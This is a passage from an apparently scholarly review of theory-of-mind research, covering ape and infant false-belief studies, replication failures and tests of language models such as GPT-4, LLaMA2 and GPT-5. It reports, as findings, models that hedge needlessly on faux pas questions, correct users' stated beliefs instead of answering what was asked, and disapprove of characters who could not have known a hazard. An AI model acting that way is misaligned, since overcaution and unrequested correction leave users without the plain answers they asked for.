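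The barrier test is a stronger reply to Heyes, although it was designed mainly to test the behaviour-rule explanation. Both groups saw the same man in the same clothes, so any reminder should have affected both equally. The apes' gaze also showed that the two groups followed the object's movements equally closely.

### Apes that help

Apes have also passed a false-belief test in which they had to act. Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017), in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, first taught 34 apes to unlock two boxes. An experimenter put an object in one box, and an assistant later moved it to the other and locked both. The experimenter either watched or was out of the room. He then tried and failed to open the box he had put the object in, and let the ape unlock one of the two.

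If he missed the move, he is presumably tugging at the empty box because he wants the object, so a helpful ape should unlock the other box. If he saw the move, he must want the empty box open for another reason. The apes unlocked the box with the object on 76.5% of trials when he had missed the move and on 53.1% when he had seen it (p = 0.015).

Perhaps the apes had noticed only that the experimenter was ignorant, and assumed that anyone who does not know where his object is must be looking for it. In a second study, the experimenter had no belief about where the object would be, because he left while the assistant was still holding it. The apes then chose the box with the object on 50.1% of trials, compared with 72.0% when he had a false belief (p = 0.027). This counts against the ignorance explanation.

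The evidence is weakest in the true-belief condition, where the apes chose at random when they should have unlocked the empty box. David Buttelmann and his colleagues had found the same pattern in 16-month-old infants in 2009, whereas 18-month-olds did choose the empty box. They suggest that it is hard to see why anyone would want to open an empty box. The assistant also moved the object furtively in the false-belief condition, glancing at the door, but had no reason to do so when the experimenter was watching. This may have drawn attention to the object's new place. The apes could also have followed a behaviour rule, assuming that people who tug at a box want whatever they last saw in it.

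Even so, the study makes it harder to describe the split as one between gaze and choice, because unlocking a box is a choice. Buttelmann and colleagues point out that apes in the earlier tests had to work out someone's belief to get food, whereas in the helping task they received a grape whichever box they unlocked. They suggest that the food in the earlier tests may have distracted the apes or strained their self-control.

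### Two systems or one

In 2009 Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed that people have two systems for predicting what others will do. *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds' Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task* summarises the theory. One system is present in infancy and works quickly and automatically, without relying on language or self-control. The other appears at around four and can represent any belief the person could hold, but it is slow and effortful. Under this theory, infants could pass gaze tests with the early system, while three-year-olds fail the spoken question because they lack the later one. Adults would have both, and apes might have something like the early system alone.

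The early system tracks "registrations" instead of beliefs. A registration links a person to an object and its location, and it lasts until the person encounters the object somewhere else. *Logistic Mixed Models to Investigate Implicit and Explicit Belief Tracking* applies this to the Sally story. Sally's registration links her to the marble in the basket and does not change when Anne moves the marble, so an observer can use it to predict where Sally will look.

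This shortcut should fail in predictable ways, which Apperly and Butterfill call signature limits. Their main example is beliefs about identity. Suppose Eve does not know that Superman and Clark Kent are the same man. She last saw Superman at the bank, has since seen Clark Kent go home, and now wants to find Superman. Someone who understands her beliefs will expect her to go to the bank. The early system only links Eve, this man and the last place she encountered him, so it will predict that she goes to his home.

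Signature limits let researchers test the theory without relying on which tasks people pass. If infants and apes use registrations, they should succeed when someone is wrong about where an object is and fail when someone is wrong about what it is. The evidence from infants conflicts. *Seeing the World From Others' Perspective* reports that how long 14-month-olds searched a box depended on what another person believed about an object's identity, but only if the infants themselves understood that one object could have two identities. Ella Fizke and colleagues, however, found no sign that toddlers understood beliefs about identity when they had to help somebody. The researchers who measured search time argue that it is a more sensitive measure than a choice between two options. Kano and his colleagues named the identity test as a necessary next step for apes.

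The rival view is that infants and adults use the same system, and that the demands of answering a spoken question hide what young children know. A three-year-old might understand Sally's belief and still say "the box", because it is hard to resist naming the place where the marble really is. On this account, gaze and spoken answers reflect the same ability, but answering is harder.

If the early system is automatic and the gaze task uses only that system, extra processing demands should make little difference to performance. *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds' Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task* reports that such demands do affect three-year-olds, even when nobody asks them a direct question, and presents this as evidence for the one-system view. This is reasonable evidence, but defenders of two systems could reply that even an automatic system needs a clear view of events and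 some memory of them.

People who show the opposite pattern would be better evidence for two systems. *Verbal Perceptual Prompts Facilitate Children's Sensitivity to False Beliefs* cites studies in which autistic people did as well as others on spoken tests of theory of mind but worse on gaze tests. Together with the three-year-olds' results, these findings would form a double dissociation, which the extra demands of the spoken question cannot explain. But autistic people might have looked differently for reasons unrelated to belief, such as how they attend to videos of people.

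The findings are also inconsistent. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) describes one study in which autistic adults did not look ahead to where a mistaken actor would go. In another, autistic adults differed from non-autistic adults only until they had seen what the actor did. A third found no difference between the groups.

### Failed replications

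The larger problem is that the gaze effects often fail to replicate. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) failed to replicate Southgate's anticipatory-looking result with 48 children aged two to three, and failed again in a preregistered study of 78 children aged 25 months. In *Eighteen-month-olds' memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task*, only 7 of 22 infants looked first at the place where an actor falsely believed a ball to be.

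In the most careful replication attempt, *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), including Southgate and Csibra themselves, tested 160 two-year-olds in two laboratories. They followed the original videos and procedure as closely as they could, but the children gave no sign of anticipating the actor's behaviour. Several other teams have also found that children fail to anticipate it even in the practice videos, in which the actor knows where everything is. Such a failure is weak evidence about children's understanding of false belief, because the task has not got them to predict even what a well-informed person will do.

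Replication problems also occur in studies of adults. Zimmer cites a 2018 review by Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy of 65 published and unpublished replication attempts at various ages, 36 of which used anticipatory looking. Failed and partial replications outnumbered successful ones.

Some of the partial successes can be explained by a habit of looking at the last place the object had been. Kano and his colleagues note that both infants and adults have tended to pass the version in which the actor sees the object move, and to fail the version in which the actor misses the move. In some studies they looked more at the wrong place than at the right one. The apes passed both versions in 2016, and the barrier test used only the harder one, so this habit does not explain their results.

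In other replications, participants looked to the correct place when an actor had a true belief but showed no preference when the belief was false. Rhesus monkeys show the same pattern. Lindsey Powell and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the infant tasks that replicate may be the ones children can pass by distinguishing knowledge from ignorance.

### ManyBabies 2

Researchers including both supporters and critics of the infant findings started a joint project, ManyBabies 2, to settle the matter. They first checked whether anticipatory looking could detect the difference between knowledge and ignorance. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults.

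The participants watched a cartoon bear chase a mouse through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. In four practice videos, the bear saw where the mouse hid and followed it. In the test, the mouse hid in one box and then switched to the other. The bear either watched the switch or was away while the mouse hid and switched boxes. The bear then entered the tunnel, and the researchers recorded which exit the participants watched during the next four seconds.

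The table shows the time spent looking at the exit nearest the mouse as a share of the time spent looking at either exit. The figures are approximate and come from the statistical model that Zimmer reproduces.

| Group | Bear knew where the mouse was | Bear did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

The adults behaved as the researchers had predicted. The toddlers did the reverse, watching the mouse's exit more when the bear did not know where the mouse was. The 95% interval for the toddlers' difference runs from 3 to 17 percentage points, so the effect is probably not zero. Neither their age nor how well they had anticipated in the practice videos explained it.

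Two-year-olds adjust their requests to what a parent has seen, so this result does not show that toddlers cannot tell knowledge from ignorance. The toddlers had also anticipated the bear's movements in the practice videos, so they understood the chase. The researchers suggest that the test video had too much going on. While the mouse was switching boxes, adults often glanced back at the bear, as if to check whether it was watching, and toddlers did so less. A more generous suggestion is that the toddlers realised the bear was lost and expected the mouse to give it a signal. Nothing in the data directly supports this, but it shows how hard it is to interpret a look. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, make the same point about infant research in general. A longer look might reflect surprise, interest, confusion or preference,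 and testing more babies does not reveal which.

When the bear was ignorant, the adults watched the wrong exit more than the right one. They seem to have assumed that an ignorant bear would make a mistake, much as Pesch and colleagues think preschoolers do with Sally. ManyBabies 2 has not yet tested false belief, and the planned false-belief version has the same two exits. If adults watch the wrong exit in that version too, they may be following the bear's false belief or merely noticing that it missed something.

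### If the gaze effects are unreliable

If infants' gaze does not reliably follow false beliefs, there is no evidence that infants succeed where three-year-olds fail, and so no dissociation to explain. Children would come to understand false belief at around four, as psychologists used to think, and the two-system theory would lose much of its support from infant studies. If Powell is right about which tasks replicate, both gaze and spoken answers would show that young children track knowledge before false belief.

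The evidence does not yet justify so strong a conclusion. Onishi and Baillargeon measured surprise, which may be easier for an infant than prediction, so failures of anticipatory looking do not automatically count against their result. But a theory of the human mind should not depend on the infant results while so many attempts to repeat them fail.

The ape results look somewhat better, because apes passed the version that human participants tend to fail and also did well in the helping task. But these successes are less independent than they seem, because Josep Call worked on all three studies, and most of the apes in the barrier test and 20 of the 34 apes that helped had been in the 2016 experiments. The evidence of failure in the cup game is no stronger, since it comes from eight chimpanzees. The tests differ in what the apes saw, whether they were competing, and whether food depended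 on the answer, and any of these differences might explain the different results. To find out whether gaze and choice really give different results, researchers would need to give the same apes both kinds of test with the same events and rewards.

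## Language models that pass one theory-of-mind test and fail another

Language models can take the written theory-of-mind tests that psychologists give to adults, and a researcher can run dozens of them on the same model in a day. This makes it much easier to find out whether a model that passes one test also passes the others. Researchers have had to design separate tests for apes and infants, who cannot read written ones such as the Strange Stories.

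In an early test in 2023, Michal Kosinski gave newly written false-belief stories to a series of OpenAI models. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, report that an early version of GPT-3 got 40% of them right, two later versions got 70% and 90%, and GPT-4 got 95%. Kosinski used stricter scoring in the study he published in 2024. Each of its 40 tasks combined a false-belief story with three true-belief controls and a reversed version of all four, and a model had to get all eight right. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, which is about as many as six-year-olds solve, according to Keller and Eisenmann (2026) in *Understanding Large Language Models*. They add that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the tasks, so that models could not have memorised them.

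### GPT-4, LLaMA2 and the faux pas test

GPT-4's success with false belief did not extend to every test. In 2023 Strachan and colleagues gave five tests to GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5 and Meta's freely downloadable LLaMA2-70B. They ran each test on each model in 15 separate chats and gave each test to about 50 people for comparison. They also wrote new items with the same logic as the published ones, in case the models had memorised the answers, and the overall pattern was similar.

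The table shows how the models' scores compared with people's. "Same" means that there was no significant difference or, for false belief, that nearly everyone got full marks.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Same | Same | Same |
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hinting task | Better | Same | Worse |
| Strange Stories | Better | Same | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Worse | Better |

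GPT-4 did better than LLaMA2 on irony but worse on faux pas. This looks like a double dissociation, and it meets Shallice's stricter standard because each model beat the other on one test.

The key question in the faux pas test is whether the speaker knew the awkward fact, for example whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. The right answer is always no. Both GPT models correctly reported that Jill would feel hurt. But on the question of what Lisa knew, nearly all their errors came from answering that the story did not give enough information. Only 2 of 349 responses stated that the speaker knew.

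Strictly speaking, the story does not give enough information to answer, because it leaves out what Lisa knew. People answer no because they assume a friend would not deliberately insult somebody's new curtains, much as they assume Maxi does not know where his mother likes to keep food.

GPT-4 might have failed to infer that Lisa did not know, considered this possibility without judging it the most likely, or judged it the most likely without committing to it. Strachan and colleagues tested these explanations by asking whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know. GPT-4 then got every item right, which counts against the first two explanations. GPT-3.5 also improved, but it still failed to recognise the faux pas in about 9% of cases.

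But the right answer to the new question was always "didn't know", so a model that gave this answer every time would get full marks. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories, each in three versions. In one version the remark suggested that the speaker did not know the awkward fact, in another that the speaker did know it, and in the neutral version it suggested neither. They also gave the stories to 900 people.

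People answered "didn't know" more often for the faux pas version than for the neutral one, and "knew" more often for the version that implied knowledge. Both GPT models showed the same pattern, but LLaMA2's answers to the neutral version and the version that implied knowledge were not significantly different. LLaMA2 also answered, for every story, that somebody had said something they should not have. People gave this answer for only 19% of the neutral stories, and GPT-4 for 15%.

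LLaMA2 did make some use of the stories, since it answered "didn't know" more often for the faux pas version than for the neutral one. With only 90 answers per version, the researchers could also have missed a modest difference between the two versions without a faux pas. But a model that reports an offensive remark in every story will score very well on a test in which every story contains one.

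The double dissociation therefore gives no reason to think that recognising a faux pas and understanding irony depend on separate abilities. GPT-4 could infer that the speaker was ignorant but was usually unwilling to state it as a fact, while LLaMA2 was biased towards the answers that happened to be scored as correct.

Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was cautious because OpenAI had trained it not to make things up. That explanation is plausible but hard to check from outside the company. The caution itself is clear enough, since even when the question was about likelihood, GPT-4 gave an uncertain answer to 42 of 90 neutral stories, compared with 28 of 303 for people.

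### EPITOME and higher-order belief

Jones and colleagues wanted to know whether exposure to language is enough to produce theory of mind, so they mainly tested a version of GPT-3 that had not had further training on people's ratings of its answers. Their battery, EPITOME, has six tasks, which they also gave to people:

| Task | GPT-3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | 74% | 83% |
| Recursive mindreading | 73% | 84% |
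| Short story | 62% | 46% |
| Strange Stories | 83% | 86% |
| Indirect requests | 50% | 63% |
| Scalar implicature (two versions) | 25% and 45% | 59% and 73% |

GPT-3 scored significantly below people on false belief, recursive mindreading and scalar implicature. It did not differ significantly from people on the other three tasks, but two of these results are misleading.

In the indirect requests task, someone in a room with a broken heater remarks that it is cold. A speaker who doesn't know the heater is broken may be asking somebody to turn it on, while one who knows is probably just complaining. People were less likely to interpret the remark as a request when the speaker knew. GPT-3 classified every remark as a request and so scored exactly 50%. Its score was not significantly different from people's only because people also found the task hard.

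Readers of the short story, by Ernest Hemingway, have to infer what an unhappy couple are thinking and feeling. GPT-3's higher score probably reflects good reading comprehension. It got all the ordinary comprehension questions right, and the 55 people who did the same averaged 57% on the questions about mental states. GPT-3's score was in the middle of this group.

Scalar implicature concerns what a speaker implies by "some". If David has looked at all three of his pizzas and says that some have cheese in the crust, he implies that not all of them do. If he has looked at only two, he may not know about the third, so he no longer implies this. GPT-3 often failed to infer "not all" even when the speaker had looked at everything. People also had trouble with the first version of the test, perhaps because "some" could refer to the pizzas David had looked at or to all three.

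The recursive mindreading task has the best control. Its questions contain up to seven nested mental states, and the control questions contain equally long chains of facts, such as who is in a class with whose sister. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the questions about mental states beyond the fifth level, while people stayed above chance up to the seventh. GPT-3 showed no such drop on the control questions, so sentence length and grammar alone are unlikely to explain its failure.

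GPT-4 did much better on a similar test. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, wrote seven short stories with true-or-false statements about the characters' mental states, and collected 29,259 responses from people in Britain. GPT-4 performed at the level of adults overall and did better than them on sixth-order statements, the hardest in the test, though there were only 14 of these, two for each story. Street and colleagues count the reader's mental state as the first, so a sixth-order statement involves five mental states within the story. The test therefore only goes up to about the level where GPT-3 had begun to fail.

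The Eyes test requires a model that can process pictures. In *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2024), Strachan and several of the same colleagues report that GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, did better than people when the photographs were upright and worse than people when they were upside down. Turning a photograph upside down doesn't change what the person in it is feeling, so GPT-4o's high score on the standard test may depend on a different way of processing the photographs from the one people use.

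All these models are several generations old, but researchers still test small models because they can examine them fully. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave EPITOME's false-belief passages to 41 models that anyone can download. Only 14 gave answers that depended reliably on whether the character had seen the object move, and the best got 74.5% right.

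Trott and colleagues also compared two ways of ending the passages. Both people and models were more likely to choose the object's old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", perhaps because people often use "thinks" to suggest that someone is wrong. The size of this effect in people was well within the models' range, but people were more sensitive than any of the models to what John had seen. Patterns in language could in principle explain the effect of "thinks", but in these models they were not enough to reproduce people's sensitivity to what a character knows.

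### Altered false-belief stories

In 2023 Tomer Ullman challenged Kosinski's results by making small changes to his stories. In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and a character who has never seen inside reads the label. She should believe that the bag contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it contained chocolate. It failed on eight such changes. Ullman argued that these failures should count for more than a high average score, because a system that understood beliefs would not fail in this way.

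This is a reasonable argument if people pass the altered stories easily, but Ullman had not tested people. When Strachan and colleagues did, they confirmed that the GPT models performed poorly, but found that their 757 human participants failed half of the alterations. People and models may fail for different reasons. Someone doing an online survey might skim the story and miss the word "transparent", which a language model is unlikely to do. But since many adults fail altered stories too, failing one can't by itself show that a model lacks theory of mind.

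The alterations also change more than the character's belief. To get the popcorn story right, a model has to use the fact that people can see through transparent bags. According to Keller and Eisenmann, Pi and colleagues examined the models' errors in a 2025 study and concluded that the models made many of them because they missed physical facts like this one. Many of the errors disappeared when the researchers spelled out the implications.

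This is some evidence that the models could work out the character's belief once they had the physical facts. But stating those facts may also have made the task too easy. If the story states that the character can see popcorn, a model can get the right answer by repeating the word "popcorn".

More recent models do better. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn tested several reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers wrote 14 new stories based on Ullman's changes, because the originals might have been in newer models' training data. In four of these, the object is in plain view when the character comes back, either in a see-through container or on top of something. The table gives the share of available points each model earned.

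| Model | Four stories with the object in plain view | Ten other altered stories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 90% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 85% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 0% | 70% |

The two versions of Claude are the same model with reasoning switched on or off, so comparing them shows the effect of reasoning. Writing out the steps considerably improved the model's answers to the ten other stories. De Haan's team concludes that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding an answer they could already reach, but does not give them a new kind of theory of mind.

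None of the models did well on the remaining four stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. In its written reasoning, Claude called this a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. The researchers think the correct answer is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene and so realise that Adu will see the flower as soon as he walks in.

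De Haan and colleagues did not test any people, so their study does not show how many would give this answer. A person could reasonably expect Adu to turn first to the place where he left the flower. Given how many people failed Ullman's versions, these four stories are weak evidence of a difference between people and models.

### Users who believe something false

People who use language models have false beliefs too, like the fictional characters in these stories. For *Belief in the Machine* (2024), Suzgun, Gur and colleagues collected 500 true statements and altered each to make a false one. They used these 1,000 statements in 13 kinds of question, making 13,000 questions in all. One kind had the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true.

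The 15 models in this first version of the study got 92.1% of these questions right when the belief was true and 54.4% when it was false. The researchers tested 24 models in the expanded version, published in 2025. GPT-4o's accuracy in that version fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones.

This dissociation is surprising because GPT-4 almost never got the Sally story wrong, although Sally's belief is also false and the story never states it. Here the user states the belief, and GPT-4o only has to confirm that the user holds it.

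The wording of some answers suggests that GPT-4o had recognised the user's belief. In one example, a user believes that "octothorpe" is another name for the % symbol and asks whether they believe this. GPT-4o explained that an octothorpe is the # symbol and that "your belief is incorrect", and then answered no. It seems to have answered whether the belief was correct instead of whether the user held it.

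In the 2024 study, the models also did better when a false belief was a third person's rather than the user's, getting 80.7% of the third-person questions right. A model that could not attribute false beliefs should do badly whoever holds them. A habit of correcting users, however, should mostly affect beliefs the user expresses, since there is less reason to correct somebody who is not there.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested this explanation on ten models that anyone can download. They added an instruction that either required the models to check whether the claim was true or told them not to. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the claim was false.

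| What the user says | No instruction | Must check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3 | 37.2 | 80.7 |
| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 62.0 |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 81.5 |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 80.6 |

The instructions moved the scores in the direction the explanation predicts, and the models' written reasoning also fits the explanation. In the sample that Nguyen and Salim examined, about 43% of the responses checked the claim. When the claim was false, only 25% of the responses that checked it were correct, compared with 76% of those that didn't.

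The right answer on this test is always yes, a weakness it shares with the original faux pas test. Telling a model not to check facts may make it agree more often, which would raise its score even if it did not track what the user believes. Nguyen and Salim suggest adding questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", which would help rule this out.

Some of the "wrong" answers may also be defensible. The gap between true and false claims was largest, at 50 percentage points, for "I vaguely remember". Remembering something, like knowing it, usually implies that it is true. If someone says they vaguely remember that QR codes come from Britain, when they come from Japan, it is natural to reply that they only think they remember it. This defence does not apply to "I believe", for which the gap was still 28 points.

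A habit of correcting users explains these results better than an inability to attribute beliefs. It does not explain everything, since the models still got about a fifth of the false beliefs in the first row wrong when the researchers told them not to check facts. This study also used different models from the original, so it provides only indirect evidence about the cause of GPT-4o's errors.

### Newer models and less familiar tests

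The best models now get nearly everything right on the standard written tests, so these tests can no longer reveal much of a dissociation. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gave 120 correct answers out of 120 to eight of the Strange Stories. In the study by de Haan and colleagues, GPT-5 also got full marks on first-order and second-order versions of the Sally story.

Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) wanted to find tests that newer models still fail. In *CogToM*, they turned 46 kinds of theory-of-mind task into multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, and gave 8,513 items to 22 models. GPT-5.1, one of the best, averaged over 80%, but its scores varied a good deal between tasks. It got 96% on a test of hidden emotions and only 62% on the See-Know task, which is about whether someone who has or hasn't looked inside a container knows what is in it.

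The order of difficulty is reversed in children, who pass the hidden-emotion task last. A preschooler who passes the See-Know task and fails the hidden-emotion task therefore forms a double dissociation with GPT-5.1. Whatever makes hidden emotions hard for children does not make them hard for every system.

Qwen-7B-Chat, an older and much smaller model, shows an even more extreme pattern, with 71% on hidden emotions and 5% on the Yummy-Yucky task, which tests whether somebody can like a food that others find disgusting. Each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The 5% score suggests the model nearly always chose the same kind of wrong answer, perhaps the food that most people would prefer.

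Tong and colleagues compare these results to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines. They suggest that the models rely on patterns in text and have no experience of perceiving things. This would explain the See-Know result, since people write a great deal about hidden feelings but rarely state that someone who has looked in a box knows what is in it.

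The way the test was built and run may also have affected the results. The researchers required the models to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, and reasoning considerably changed Claude's answers to the altered stories. GPT-5.1 also wrote most of the items, and when its answers conflicted with the human annotators', the researchers revised or removed the item. This may have inflated GPT-5.1's scores in general, but it does not explain the model's poor score on See-Know.

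The models did worst on questions about what another person can see from their position. The median score was about 20%, which is below chance, although the human annotators agreed on every item. The models may struggle with spatial reasoning rather than with reasoning about minds. Researchers could test this by asking what a camera would photograph from the same position, a question similar to the false-photograph task. If the models failed that question too, their low scores would be weak evidence about theory of mind.

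Games can test theory of mind without a story. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a game in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a computer program that predicted how its choices would affect the employee's expectations. A player who can work out what the employer expects should earn more.

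| Player | Average earnings | Average earnings when the model predicted the employer's move first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

GPT-5 did not differ significantly from the 67 people who played the game, and it did better than people in a version of rock-paper-scissors. The other models earned significantly less than people until the researchers asked them to predict the employer's move, after which GPT-4.1 matched people.

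GPT-4.1 may have been able to predict its opponent but needed a reminder to do so, since its predictions were better than chance. That explanation doesn't fit DeepSeek, whose predictions were no better than chance, or Gemini, whose predictions were worse, even though both models earned much more. Groups of players that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so some of the improvement may have come from being less predictable. Earnings in this game therefore don't measure theory of mind alone.

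None of these studies tested the models released in late 2026, so the failures they found may already be out of date. GPT-5.1 might also have passed the See-Know task if it had been able to reason before answering.

### Whether models' scores go together

Comparing two models with strikingly different results can mislead for the same reasons as comparing two such patients. Testing many models, as earlier studies did with adults, would be more informative because it would show whether those that do well on one test also do well on others.

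The closest study is *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), in which Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues tested 48 models on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets about pragmatics, the use of context to work out what a speaker means. The models' average scores in the two areas correlated at 0.68, far higher than most correlations between adults' scores on different theory-of-mind tests.

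The two figures aren't really comparable. Averaging over many sets of questions removes much of the noise that weakens correlations between single tests. The models also ranged in size from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (adjustable connections). Larger models did better in both areas, which raises the correlation much as mixing children and adults does in studies of people.

Larger models also tend to score higher on false-belief tests. Trott and colleagues found that accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with a tenfold increase in parameters.

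Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to address this problem. After controlling for each model's size and whether it had further training, they found that a model's theory-of-mind score predicted its pragmatics score better than its scores on two general language tests did. This is some evidence of a more specific connection. But one language test covers grammar and the other covers whether one sentence follows from another, so neither measures the ability to follow a long story, which would help with both theory of mind and pragmatics.

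The 48 models are also not independent of one another. They come from seven families, and models in the same family often share training data and methods, which may give them the same strengths and weaknesses regardless of how those abilities are related.

The study also does not show whether different theory-of-mind abilities go together, because it combines all 22 sets into one score. The researchers could predict accuracy better when they knew which mental states a set of questions was about, particularly whether it involved perception. This shows that some kinds of question are harder than others for models in general, but not that some models are good at one kind and others at another, which is what a dissociation requires.

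To find that out, researchers would need to correlate scores on individual tasks across models of similar size, and include control questions that are as long and complicated as the tasks but not about minds. The scores from *CogToM* could be a start, though 22 models are few for comparing 46 tasks. If false-belief scores correlated as strongly with scores on false photographs as with scores on faux pas, there would be little reason to think the models have an ability specific to mental states, let alone several.

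## Language models that identify a belief but do not use it

The hidden-emotion task and the See-Know task use stories that differ in length, wording and the facts a reader needs. If a model passes the first task and fails the second, any of these differences might explain the result. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the story the same and changing only the question.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, did this with stories of just two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. They asked language models three questions about each story:

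- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (She will pay.)
- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The question about awareness tests explicit theory of mind, the ability to say what someone knows or believes. The other two questions test applied theory of mind, the ability to use what someone knows or believes to predict or judge what they do. Gu and colleagues took these terms from clinical psychology, where Tiffany Hutchins and colleagues had used them in 2016 to compare males with autism, males with ADHD and males with neither.

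The story never mentions what Mary sees or thinks, so a model has to infer that nobody can see into a closed can. Language models wrote 3,600 such stories about ten types of situation, such as hidden faults in second-hand goods. Three people checked each story, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that all three accepted. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the 21 models in the expanded version of the study.

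| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Llama-3.1-405B got the judgment question wrong nine times out of ten, so something must have biased it towards the wrong answer. A single dissociation often means only that one task is harder than the other, but difficulty alone should have led the model to guess.

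GPT-4o's written reasoning suggests what this might be. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake in it towards a community garden. When asked to think step by step about what the neighbour would do, GPT-4o reasoned that a snake is dangerous and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control. Yet when the researchers asked whether the neighbour knew about the snake, GPT-4o correctly answered no.

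### What the scores can hide

In every *SimpleToM* story, the person asked about does not know the important fact, so the right answer is always "no" to the mental-state question and "reasonable" to the judgment question. A model that always gave these answers would get full marks on both, much as LLaMA2's bias towards answering that the speaker did not know raised its score on the faux pas test. True-belief versions would have been a useful control, although Gu and colleagues had the usual reason for testing false beliefs.

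The larger models' high scores on mental states probably do not come entirely from a habit of answering no, since GPT-4 also did well on Kosinski's tasks, which had true-belief controls. The low scores on judgment are harder to interpret. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, got 50.0% of the judgments right, far more than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o did much better on both of the other questions. This is probably not a real double dissociation, because Ministral was probably guessing, and guessing scores higher on the judgment question than consistently disapproving does.

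Gu and colleagues tried several other wordings of the judgment question, including whether it was wrong of Mary to pay. Three strong models never got more than 30% right, so the word "reasonable" does not explain the failures. But in every version, the model has to approve of an action that the story has just shown to be a bad idea. Developers train models to warn people about hazards, which may lead the models to object even when the character could not have known.

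Some of the intended answers are also debatable. In one story, William has an infected spider bite under his clothes, and a coworker invites him to a volleyball tournament and expects him to accept enthusiastically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that expecting enthusiasm was unreasonable whether or not the coworker knew about the bite, and many people might agree.

The behaviour question is better evidence, because it does not ask for approval. But a model may misunderstand this question too. Storytellers usually mention a venomous snake only if it is going to matter, so a model that has learned this convention might expect somebody to notice the snake.

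### Missing capacity or unused competence

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports an even greater contrast. Llama-3.1-8B got 99.4% of the mental-state questions right but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions. Its average over all three kinds of question was 51.5%, from which a reader could not infer either score.

The size of the gap depends partly on how researchers score the answers. Saxena and colleagues counted the answer to which the model assigned the higher probability as its choice. Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model. The studies differ much more on another small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, which made 23.4% correct judgments in the earlier study and 74.0% in the later one. Still, both models did much worse on behaviour than on mental states in both studies.

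Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations. The model may lack some of the reasoning it needs to get from a belief to a behaviour, which they call a capacity limitation, or it may have all the knowledge it needs but fail to apply it under ordinary conditions, which they call latent competence.

Llama's score on questions about behaviour, such as Mary's, rose from 28.9% to 63.2% when it was first shown the mental-state question and the answer it had given. Since this reminder contained only the model's own answer, the result seems to favour the view that Llama already had the relevant ability but had not used it.

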